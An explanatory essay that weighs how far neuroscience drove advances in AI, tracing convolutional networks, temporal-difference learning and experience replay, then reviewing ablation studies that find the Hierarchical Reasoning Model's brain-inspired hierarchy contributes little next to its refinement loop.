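The best-known defence of using neuroscience in AI comes from DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argues that very few of the many possible designs for an intelligent system would work, so it makes sense to study the human brain, the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Brain research can suggest new algorithms and validate old ones. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have, that algorithm probably deserves more effort.

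"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" makes strong historical claims. It says that recordings from the visual cortex "directly inspired" several operations in convolutional networks, and that theories of memory did the same for experience replay, a training technique in DeepMind's Atari-playing program. It also calls the development of temporal-difference learning "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal conditioning. However, the paper defines "neuroscience" broadly, to include psychology and the study of behaviour. This makes its case easier to prove, because research on learning can count as neuroscience even if it involved no brain recordings.

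*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) goes further and calls neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. Its 27 authors include Yann LeCun, who trained the first practical convolutional network, so at least one of the engineers concerned accepts that neuroscience contributed. The paper also traces the design of the ordinary digital computer to what John von Neumann knew about the brain. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, von Neumann's 1945 report on that design cites only one work, a paper on the logic of nerve cells. Computer science and neuroscience then rapidly diverged, so this early influence is little guide to later progress.

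Zador and colleagues concede that the brain only "loosely inspired" attention in AI, that AI researchers often use neuroscience findings that are decades old, and that the two fields now exchange ideas far less than they once did.

Both papers argue for more research in a field where many of their authors work, so their histories need checking. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) checks some of that history and concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to the study of the brain. Gershman works in a psychology department and a centre for brain science, so this conclusion comes from within the field.

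### Convolutional networks

In 1959 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each cell responded to light in only one small region of the view, its receptive field. Light in the middle of the field might excite the cell while light to the side inhibited it, or the reverse. They called these simple cells. They later described complex cells, which respond to a pattern such as an edge anywhere within a region, as if each pooled the outputs of several simple cells.

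Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron in 1980. Some layers detect patterns in small patches of the image, and the layers between them pool the outputs of neighbouring detectors, so later layers respond to larger, more complicated patterns. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type with backpropagation to read handwritten postal codes.

These networks depend on weight sharing, which means that a detector uses the same parameters, or weights, at every position. For a detector that looks at patches of 5 × 5 pixels, the output at position (i, j) is

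y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where x is the image and the sum runs over the 25 pixels of the patch. The weights w do not depend on i or j. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 24 × 24 = 576 positions for such a patch. With separate weights at each position, the network would have to learn 14,400 numbers for this one detector. With shared weights it learns 25, and it learns them from all 576 positions at once.

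Gershman points out that weight sharing contradicts the recordings. It treats all the receptive fields in a set as shifted copies of one another, but Hubel and Wiesel had stressed how much the fields varied. Some had long narrow centres and others had large ones, and in many the regions on either side differed in size and shape. The fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2). Some 36 cells responded to only one eye, while nine responded to either. In 1974 they also reported that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of vision, in a study Fukushima did not cite.

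Weight sharing made the networks practical because it greatly reduced the number of weights. Fukushima also had a reason for it that did not come from the research on cats. He wanted pattern recognition "unaffected by shift in position", in the words of his 1980 paper's title. Weight sharing arguably simplifies the biology without contradicting it, since cells in different places do detect broadly similar things. But a brain could hardly share weights in this way, because a connection that changes in one place has no obvious means of changing its counterparts elsewhere.

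Convolutional networks are still the best example of engineers transferring a specific mechanism from the brain. Fukushima acknowledged that small receptive fields and the alternation of detecting and pooling came from Hubel and Wiesel's work. Engineers added weight sharing and backpropagation. Engineers may also have more to learn from the visual cortex. Gershman notes that models based on Hubel and Wiesel's account explain surprisingly little of the activity there, and that some engineers have begun to build networks whose detectors vary with distance from the centre of the image.

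### Temporal-difference learning

A program that learns from reward often gets the reward late. If it wins a game after 40 moves, the result alone does not tell it which moves were good. Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with this by predicting the future reward from each situation and correcting each prediction with the next one, so the program need not wait for the final result. The simplest version of the rule is

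V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the predicted future reward from situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and r is any reward received on the way. The learning rate α scales the correction, and γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The term in square brackets, the TD error, measures how much better or worse things turned out than the program predicted a moment earlier.

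Suppose an animal hears a bell, then sees a light, then gets food worth 1. Both predictions start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first trial, the bell's prediction stays at 0 because the light's prediction is also 0. The food then raises the light's prediction to 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second trial, the bell's prediction rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225 when the light appears, before any food arrives. The food then raises the light's prediction to 0.75. After many trials, the bell's prediction approaches 0.9 and the light's approaches 1.

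The example resembles a conditioning experiment because Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the computer scientists most associated with the method, were trying to explain such experiments. Hassabis and colleagues emphasise second-order conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov had described by the 1920s. An animal that has learned that a light means food will start responding to a bell that comes before the light, even if the bell has never been followed by food. The TD rule explains this because it uses the prediction at the light to update the prediction at the bell, even when no food arrives.

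Gershman compares two publications by Sutton and Barto to find out whether the animal experiments produced the algorithm. These are their first major paper on conditioning, from 1981, and a 1990 book chapter. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter uses TD learning, which Sutton had set out fully in 1988. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto might have found the algorithm by 1981. They spent the years between clarifying what problem a reward-driven learner has to solve, and the solution then improved their account of animal conditioning.

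The comparison shows that the experiments were not enough to produce TD learning, but they could still have helped. A researcher can know of a puzzle for years before solving it, and second-order conditioning was a useful test because some candidate rules would fail it. Engineers also had other ways to reach the idea. Gershman mentions that similar algorithms had worked on some problems before anyone understood why, and TD learning is closely related to dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning a series of decisions. The influence of animal research was therefore a fairly strong case of loose inspiration, since Sutton and Barto took a question and some tests from it but no mechanism.

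The link to dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal, came later. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of dopamine cells resembles the TD error. In monkeys, the cells fire when an unexpected reward arrives. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead, and they briefly stop firing if the reward fails to come. The rule gives the same pattern. After training, the error is positive when the bell sounds unexpectedly, 1 − 1 = 0 when the food arrives, and 0 − 1 = −1 when the food is missing.

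This is one of the closest matches between an algorithm and the brain. Zador and colleagues write that insights into behaviour and "neural activity during learning" directly inspired reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto followed neuroscience, including Eric Kandel's work on simple forms of learning, and considered whether their rules were biologically plausible. But the dopamine findings were published nine years after Sutton's paper, and the researchers who interpreted them already had the algorithm to compare them with.

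### Experience replay and DQN

DQN, or deep Q-network, is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. It combined a convolutional network with Q-learning, a form of TD learning from 1989 that predicts the future reward for each possible action. The first version, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), beat all earlier methods on six games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested a later version on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It did very badly on games that need long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

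Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often been unstable. Successive screens are nearly identical, so training on them in order gives the network little variety. The network's actions also skew its training data. If it currently rates moving left highest, most of its new examples come from the left of the screen, and it may get stuck with a poor strategy.

Experience replay reduces both problems. At each step DQN stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory that covers the latest million frames. It then draws 32 of these records at random and adjusts the network to reduce the average of

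[r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²,

where Q(s, a) is the predicted future reward for action a in situation s, and the maximum is over the actions available next. Random draws mix old and new situations, and the program can learn from the same record several times. Q⁻ is an older copy of the network, called the target network, which DQN updates only occasionally so that the target does not move with every adjustment.

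Mnih and colleagues switched off replay and the target network in shorter training runs of 10 million frames on five games.

| Game | Full DQN | Without target network | Without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 |

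Replay multiplied DQN's score by between 2.6 (River Raid) and 31 (Breakout), and it raised the score more than the target network did in every game except Seaquest.

Mnih and colleagues call replay "biologically inspired" and cite in support two papers on the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories, and a 1993 thesis by the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin. When they describe the algorithm in detail, they cite only Lin, as did the 2013 paper.

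Lin had introduced the technique two years before the thesis, in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991), as one of three ways to speed up slow learning algorithms. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) gave a fuller account. Lin's programs had to find food and avoid enemies in a small simulated world. The standard algorithms used each experience once and then threw it away, which Lin considered wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to obtain. The solution was to store experiences and present them to the algorithm again. This is purely an engineering argument, and the paper cites no work on the hippocampus.

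Lin's work also came before most of the biological evidence. Mnih and colleagues cite a 1995 theory that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them so that the rest of the cortex can learn them slowly. Some evidence predated Lin's work, including a 1989 report by Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson that hippocampal cells active while a rat was awake were also more active in the sleep that followed. Nothing suggests that Lin used this finding.

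The 1995 theory drew partly on AI research. It was an attempt to explain how the brain avoids a problem that researchers had found in artificial neural networks, which tend to forget an old task when they train on a new one. Neural network research therefore influenced neuroscientists' ideas about replay at least as clearly as the reverse.

DeepMind may still have had the hippocampus in mind when it revived Lin's technique. According to R&D World, Dharshan Kumaran and Hassabis, who both co-wrote the DQN paper, also worked on extending the 1995 theory. That background could have made them more willing to try replay, which would be loose inspiration, but the algorithm itself is a case of later discovery. DQN does not copy the hippocampus closely, because it draws single moments at random, whereas the hippocampus replays whole sequences at high speed. Lin's version replayed sequences backwards,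 and in 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson found that the rat hippocampus sometimes does this too.

### How long the ideas took

The table gives the time between each biological finding and the first prominent success of the related method.

| Method | Finding | First algorithm | Prominent success | Years from finding to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Receptive fields, 1959 | Neocognitron, 1980 | Reading postal codes, 1989 | 30 |
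| TD learning | Second-order conditioning, by 1927 | Sutton's paper, 1988 | Expert backgammon, 1995 | 68 |
| Experience replay | Reactivation in sleep, 1989 | Lin's paper, 1991 | DQN, 2013 | 24 |

These dates depend partly on which events are chosen. Convolutional networks took 53 years if AlexNet counts as the success. *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI* (Huckins) dates the first trial of such networks to 1969, which would make the first step much shorter. The 24 years for replay do not measure how long engineers took to use the finding, since Lin did not use it.

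The delays between research on brains or behaviour and the AI methods credited to it are long on any reasonable choice of dates, and advances in biology did not end them. Convolutional networks needed a training method, large datasets and fast chips. TD learning needed a clear statement of the problem, and experience replay became widely known only when deep networks did. A forecaster who read Hubel and Wiesel in 1960 might have guessed that their work would matter to machine vision, but could not have guessed when.

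Other supposed borrowings are harder to date because people disagree about what engineers borrowed. Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout, which switches off random units, to the irregular firing of neurons. The Transmitter traces it to the failure of synapses, the connections between neurons, to pass on signals. One account traces pooling by taking the largest of several inputs to complex cells, and the other traces it to neurons that inhibit their neighbours. Some of these links are probably resemblances that people noticed afterwards, although dropout could have had two sources. The brain has so many mechanisms that almost any useful operation will look like one of them.

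### Convergence as a guide

Gershman doubts that researchers can derive algorithms directly from brain data. The principles are not evident from the data alone, so a neuroscientist has to know what kind of structure to look for. Many of neuroscience's most useful ideas came from outside the field, including from information theory and statistics. The usual reply is that inspiration will always be loose because nobody could copy every detail of the brain. Gershman agrees, but thinks this risks making the claim of inspiration empty.

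Gershman proposes looking for convergence instead. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Gershman considers convergence neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, and most useful when ordinary benchmarks can't show which candidate is better. Hassabis and colleagues mean much the same by validation, so they disagree with Gershman more about the history than about what to do next.

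The heuristic of preferring brain-like designs would have worked well for replay. By the mid-1990s there was good evidence that the hippocampus does something similar, so a laboratory following the heuristic could have worked on replay long before DQN. But the same heuristic would have been a poor guide to the transformer. According to The Transmitter, recurrent networks seemed the most promising approach to language in the years before 2017, partly because brains are full of recurrent connections. That would have given the laboratory a reason to stay with the LSTM.

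Convergence also depends on whether one compares mechanisms or representations. The transformer's mechanism looks unlike the brain's, but the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko's group found that language models represent sentences in ways that resemble human brain activity. The group found this resemblance only after the transformer had already succeeded. Fedorenko describes the work in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of an August 2025 workshop.

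Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a stricter comparison, in which a model of the brain should match both its behaviour and its internal activity, and should differ from a brain no more than one individual's brain differs from another's. If two people's brain responses agreed at 0.8 on some measure and a model agreed with each of them at 0.6, the model would fail even if it behaved exactly like a person. This is a sensible standard for models of the brain, but Feather and colleagues accept that the brain may not be the upper limit of intelligence. A capable system could fail the test for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

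Selection bias also weakens this evidence, because neuroscientists often search the brain for algorithms that engineers have already invented, as they did with TD learning. This makes them more likely to find a match with a famous algorithm than with an equally good one that nobody has tested. A match is still evidence, especially one as detailed as the dopamine pattern, but it would be stronger if neuroscientists had arrived at the algorithm independently.

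### Whether language models drew on neuroscience

Recent advances in language models owe very little to recent neuroscience. The main candidate for a borrowed idea is attention, which plausibly descends from work in psychology and neuroscience showing that people concentrate on one part of a scene at a time. Engineers then built networks that process an image in a series of glimpses, and others used attention to select information from a network's memory, including in machine translation. Huckins also traces the transformer to psychological research on attention, but notes that it does not obviously resemble networks in the brain.

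Engineers inherited the general idea of selecting information, but the transformer's operation differs from attention in the brain. As The Transmitter explains, attention in the brain, unlike the transformer's, favours some information according to a person's expectations and goals. The transformer also has no internal sense of time, and it multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons. Fellous and colleagues describe the mechanism as "rather abstract" but akin to the way neurons in the visual cortex take account of context. They do not claim that the transformer's inventors used this resemblance. Attention in language models is therefore only loosely inspired by the brain, as Zador and colleagues concede.

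Reasoning models are distantly linked to animal research because they learn from reward. But DeepSeek trained R1 without temporal-difference (TD) learning. It used GRPO, an algorithm that omits PPO's prediction network, the part of PPO most like TD learning. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, a small network that its developers based on the brain's slow and fast processing, is a rare recent attempt to borrow more directly from neuroscience.

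In *Neuroscience → AI*, a set of slides for a 2023 meeting at the US National Academies, the neuroscientist and computer scientist Ankit Patel (2023) asks why the most powerful models seem to need so little from recent neuroscience experiments. Patel had worked on MICrONS, a large project that mapped part of a mouse's visual cortex, and wondered why it had not had more impact on AI. Patel answers that engineers can build intelligent systems without understanding intelligence deeply, and mostly need more data and computing power. However, Patel argues that new brain experiments meant to improve AI should meet a higher standard than ideas, because an experiment may cost millions of dollars while engineers can test an idea cheaply on a computer.

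If a published finding about the brain contained a much better algorithm in usable form, one team could test it quickly and at little expense, so AI could advance suddenly. Neuroscientists have published a great deal since the 1990s, but no finding from that period has yet had an effect on AI comparable to that of convolutional networks.

### The replies of NeuroAI advocates

Advocates of NeuroAI, research that joins neuroscience and AI, reply most directly that few people have looked. Zador and colleagues regard the decline in exchange between the two fields as a missed opportunity, and want to train more researchers fluent in both. The reply is plausible, but DeepMind's record fits it poorly. DeepMind employed many such researchers, yet the algorithm in its DQN paper came from a computer scientist.

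The engineer Jason Eshraghian offers a different explanation in the report by Fellous and colleagues, arguing that good ideas from neuroscience go unused because they don't suit GPUs. GPUs are much less efficient when most units are inactive, as most neurons are at any moment. If this is right, the lack of recent successes is due more to the hardware than to the ideas. It would also make a sudden advance less likely, because someone would have to develop and manufacture new chips before the ideas became useful.

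Advocates also point to goals that current methods serve badly, most clearly energy efficiency. By Zador and colleagues' figures, the brain uses about 20 watts, while training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since millions of people can use one trained model and the brain's figure leaves out the energy used in evolution. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much more efficient computation is possible. In the panel discussion that Huckins reports, the computer scientist James Landay hoped that the brain could inspire algorithms that use less power. Dan Yamins, who studies both AI and neuroscience, replied that AI need not follow new findings about the brain to work well.

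Learning continuously without forgetting is another such goal. A mechanism from the brain quickly led to a working method, but it did not solve the problem. Neuroscientists found that when an animal learns a task, some of the synapses involved become larger and less changeable, which seems to protect the memory. In 2017 DeepMind researchers built a similar rule into a method called elastic weight consolidation. After the network learns one task, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task, then keeps the important ones near their old values while the network learns the next. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that this allowed continual learning "at large scale". Nine years later, Fellous and colleagues still list continual learning as an open problem for language models, and say that attempts to add it damage what the models learned at first.

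Zador and colleagues prefer to start with the abilities people share with other animals. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver, for example, would pass by building dams as a real one does. Fellous and colleagues suggest that a body is necessary for general intelligence, because every agreed example of a generally intelligent agent has one. That argument is weak by itself, because every agreed example is also made of living cells, and few of these researchers would conclude that cells are necessary.

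The neuroscientist Blake Richards gives a more modest defence in the same report. Just as birds and aeroplanes both have to deal with lift and friction, brains and AI systems both have to work out which parts to adjust after a mistake, so researchers in each field should take an interest in what the other finds. The shared problem would explain why the same algorithms keep appearing in both fields without anyone having copied them. The argument gives engineers a reason to read neuroscience, but not a reason to expect the next large advance to come from it.

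The advocates themselves mostly give long timelines. The neuromorphic engineers at the 2025 workshop hoped to see, within five years, a fully mapped mouse brain copied in brain-like hardware and more biologically realistic neurons in AI. They add that these five-year aims may be too optimistic. They put a similar copy of a monkey brain ten years away, and both a copy of a human brain and an AI supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt more than twenty years away. Christopher Kanan, another participant, is bolder and predicts that the first genuinely human-like AI systems will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be language models.

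## Experiments that remove the brain-inspired part

A history can show when a method borrowed an idea, but not whether the method needed that idea to work. An ablation can test this, at least in principle. Engineers train a system with and without one part, keep everything else the same, and attribute the difference in score to that part. The results may not match the history. For example, switching off replay severely reduced DQN's scores in several games, even though replay came from an engineering argument and not from research on the hippocampus.

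It is hard to remove a brain-inspired module while keeping everything else the same. If engineers delete the module, the system also loses parameters and does less computation, so its score may fall for reasons unrelated to the idea behind the module. A fairer test replaces the module with an ordinary one of the same size. Even this test measures only what the module adds to the finished system. If it adds nothing, reading about the brain may still have led the designers to another part that helps.

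### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which a Singapore company called Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025, has had more of this testing than most brain-inspired designs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, start from the observation that higher areas of the cortex work on longer timescales than lower ones. HRM imitates this with two small transformers, one fast and one slow:

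z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step,

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every T steps.

Here x is the puzzle, and z_L and z_H are the lists of numbers that the fast and slow modules carry forward. The slow module is supposed to plan while the fast one works out details. In the main experiments T is 2 and the model runs two such cycles, so one pass has four fast updates and two slow ones. The model then computes its answer from z_H.

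An outer refinement loop repeats the whole pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the state the previous pass reached. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and immediately adjusts the parameters. A small extra component learns to predict whether to stop or continue.

HRM has 27 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Most of the excitement was about its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle includes two or three examples of a hidden transformation, and the solver has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues report a score of 40.3% for HRM, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

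HRM scored about twice as high as an ordinary transformer of the same size. Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the combination of HRM's brain-inspired two-speed hierarchy and its adaptive loop. The ordinary transformer lacked both, so this comparison can't separate the hierarchy's contribution from the loop's.

They also looked for a resemblance to real brains, using the participation ratio, which roughly counts the independent directions in which a network's activity varies:

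PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance in one direction. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while a single nonzero one gives 1. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a ratio of 89.95 and the fast one 30.22, so the slow module's was about three times as high. The corresponding figure for higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained HRM had almost no difference between its modules, so the pattern came from learning. Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is only correlational.

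### ARC Prize's tests

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, first checked HRM's headline result on puzzles that it keeps off the internet. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The foundation gives the published score as 41% and considers the drop on the high side of normal variation. If HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles, the foundation would have expected a score of about 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, HRM scored 2%, or two or three tasks out of 120.

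ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and kept the rest of the system, including the outer loop, unchanged. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM. The two performed equally with one pass. A gap opened with more passes, then narrowed as the number of passes grew. Increasing or decreasing the number of fast or slow steps made HRM perform worse.

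The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing a single refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

ARC Prize acknowledges that HRM does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, and that nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. Both flaws in the comparison favour HRM, so the hierarchy may be worth less than five points. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues point out that ARC puzzles usually need only a few transformations. A slow planner might matter more on longer problems.

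Another ARC Prize experiment shows that most of HRM's ability came from learning each tested puzzle separately. When HRM answers a puzzle, it gets only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle. It must already have learned from the puzzle's examples, during training, which transformation belongs to that code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code is missing from its training data. The original training set contained examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, though not their test answers, and from 560 other tasks. When ARC Prize trained the model on examples from the 400 evaluation tasks alone, HRM still scored 31%, compared with 41% after training on the full set.

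Engineers already had close equivalents of the outer loop, though Wang and colleagues can fairly call it brain-inspired too. They compare it to feedback connections in the cortex, and the repeated training signal to brain rhythms that regulate learning. ARC Prize likens the loop to the Universal Transformer, a 2019 design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and the idea of learning when to stop goes back to a 2016 paper by Alex Graves. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, add that HRM's training closely resembles that of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The parts of HRM that contributed most to its performance look like a recombination of existing techniques, even if neuroscience inspired them.

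### Tests on Sudoku and mazes

Sudoku is a better test of the slow planner. The puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme collection force a good conventional solver to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained four other networks of 25 to 28 million parameters on these puzzles and compared them with the published HRM. An ordinary transformer that made one pass solved under 1%. A transformer that refined a single state over 16 passes, with no fast and slow modules, solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. Solving these puzzles evidently required repeated passes but not a hierarchy.

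The comparison slightly favors the simpler network. Its 51.4% is the best score from several training checkpoints tested on the same 500 puzzles, and two epochs (rounds of training) later it had fallen to 25.4%. Rodrigues and Kang also did not retrain HRM.

Other groups got much the same result in different experiments. Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and doubled the layers in the fast one. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared separate modules with a single shared one at equal parameter counts. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life simulation, and the two were nearly equal on arithmetic.

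Rodrigues and Kang also altered HRM's internal states while it was running. On Sudoku, the developing solution was mostly in the slow module, as one might expect of a planner. But on mazes, replacing the fast module's state with one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth pass onward, while replacing the slow module's state had little effect until the last pass. The labels "planner" and "worker" therefore don't describe a stable division of labour.

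These findings bear on Gershman's proposal to treat a match with the brain as a sign that an algorithm is on the right track. HRM matched the brain in its participation ratios, but the match was associated with a structure that the model could do without. The ratios may still describe how two-speed networks organise themselves, but they were a poor guide to why HRM solved puzzles.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

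If the hierarchy contributes little, a designer should be able to drop it and focus the work elsewhere. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, did this four months after HRM appeared. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau complains that HRM's paper had no ablation table and relied so heavily on biology that readers couldn't tell which parts helped.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the outer loop and the two carried states, but the states have a plainer meaning: one is the current answer and the other is working memory. A single two-layer network updates both, revising the working memory six times and then the answer once. TRM drops the separate slow network, half the layers, and the biological argument.

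TRM also drops HRM's learning shortcut. The usual way to train a network that runs repeatedly is to trace each error back through every repetition, which takes a lot of memory. HRM traces it only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues argued for this partly on the grounds that it saves memory and partly on the grounds that a brain is unlikely to keep a full record of its past activity. The mathematical justification for the shortcut requires the network's states to have stopped changing, and Jolicoeur-Martineau shows that HRM's states almost certainly have not. TRM instead traces errors through all seven updates in the final round of each pass.

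The table gives results on Sudoku-Extreme, with one change to TRM at a time.

| Version | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks | 10 million | 82.4% |
| TRM without averaging its parameters over training | 5 million | 79.9% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 10 million | 79.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% |
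| TRM with HRM's learning shortcut | 5 million | 56.5% |

The shortcut lowered the score by 31 points, nearly the whole difference between TRM and HRM. Wang and colleagues had recommended it as closer to the brain, but it was the most harmful feature in the table. Tracing errors further back doesn't always help, though. In arithmetic tests by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, an intermediate distance gave the best results on unfamiliar problems.

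The row for two separate networks is weaker evidence against hierarchy than it looks, because that version had twice as many parameters and larger networks tended to memorise the puzzles when trained on only 1,000 of them. In the size-matched comparison by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku. Some evidence also supports HRM's division into two states, since TRM's accuracy fell to 71.9% when it carried only one.

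*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) traces another HRM failure to the same shortcut. The model can solve very hard Sudokus yet fail one with a single blank cell, because it may keep changing an answer that is already right. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. Combining that with many varied attempts at each puzzle raised accuracy to 96.9%, and none of these changes came from neuroscience.

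TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, against HRM's 40.3%, and 7.8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against HRM's 5.0%. These scores came from a 7-million-parameter version with attention, because the version without attention that did so well on Sudoku scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved no mazes. TRM also depends on puzzle codes, as HRM does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) confirms that TRM can't work without them, and finds that it reaches most of its performance after the first recursion step.

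### How much the loop matters

The outer loop now looks like the real discovery, though its value varies widely between tasks. Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained the main models in a common system, along with a control that makes no repeated refinements. The Universal Reasoning Model (URM) is another simplified successor to HRM.

| Model | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
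| Control without repetition | 18.3% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 1.7% |
| HRM | 50.0% | 71.1% | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| TRM | 87.4% | 80.0% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| URM | 77.6% | 80.2% | 53.3% | 7.5% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 98.4% | 84.7% | 59.5% | 11.7% |

Repetition greatly improves results on Sudoku and mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, the control scores only seven points below HRM, whereas removing the loop halved the score in ARC Prize's tests. This is probably because the control was trained better than ARC Prize's single-pass model, which would mean that ARC Prize overestimated how much the loop helps.

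Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small, ordinary transformer that learned from the public puzzles in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, level with TRM. Vakde's training method differed from TRM's in many ways, so this isn't a controlled ablation, but it does show that a model can match TRM's scores on ARC puzzles without the hierarchy or the loop. Like HRM and TRM, Vakde's system trains on examples from the puzzles it will be tested on.

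These experiments all use one family of models, mostly on grid puzzles. They don't test spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, or brain-inspired designs for continual learning. The loop may well be useful outside puzzles. *Reasoning Across Space* applies TRM to maps of gene activity in tissue, where it beat ordinary supervised models with the same number of parameters.

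### Where the small models stand in 2026

HRM's successors have improved steadily. Among the models in the table, the best reported score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 40.3% in June 2025 to 59.5% in September 2026. That rise took several designs, and no single step was as large as people expected in the original excitement. Shakhvalieva and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to more stable training.

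On ARC-AGI-2, the small models are far behind the best commercial language models. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports 6.67% on semi-private tasks for a TRM trained within the computing limits of the 2025 ARC Prize contest. According to ARC Prize (2025), that year's winning entry reached 24% by combining TRM-based parts with a larger system that also trained on the test puzzles' examples. The best commercial language model ARC Prize had verified at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. HRM scored 2% and cost $1.68 per task because it had to train for each new set of puzzles, so small networks aren't necessarily cheap to use.

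In the same December 2025 review, ARC Prize judged that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, and that efficiency still needed new ideas. The judgement about accuracy held up well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with a top score of 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used a 176-billion-parameter language model, compressed to run on four modest graphics chips, and had separate agents write and test programs for each puzzle. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices, not to any single component.

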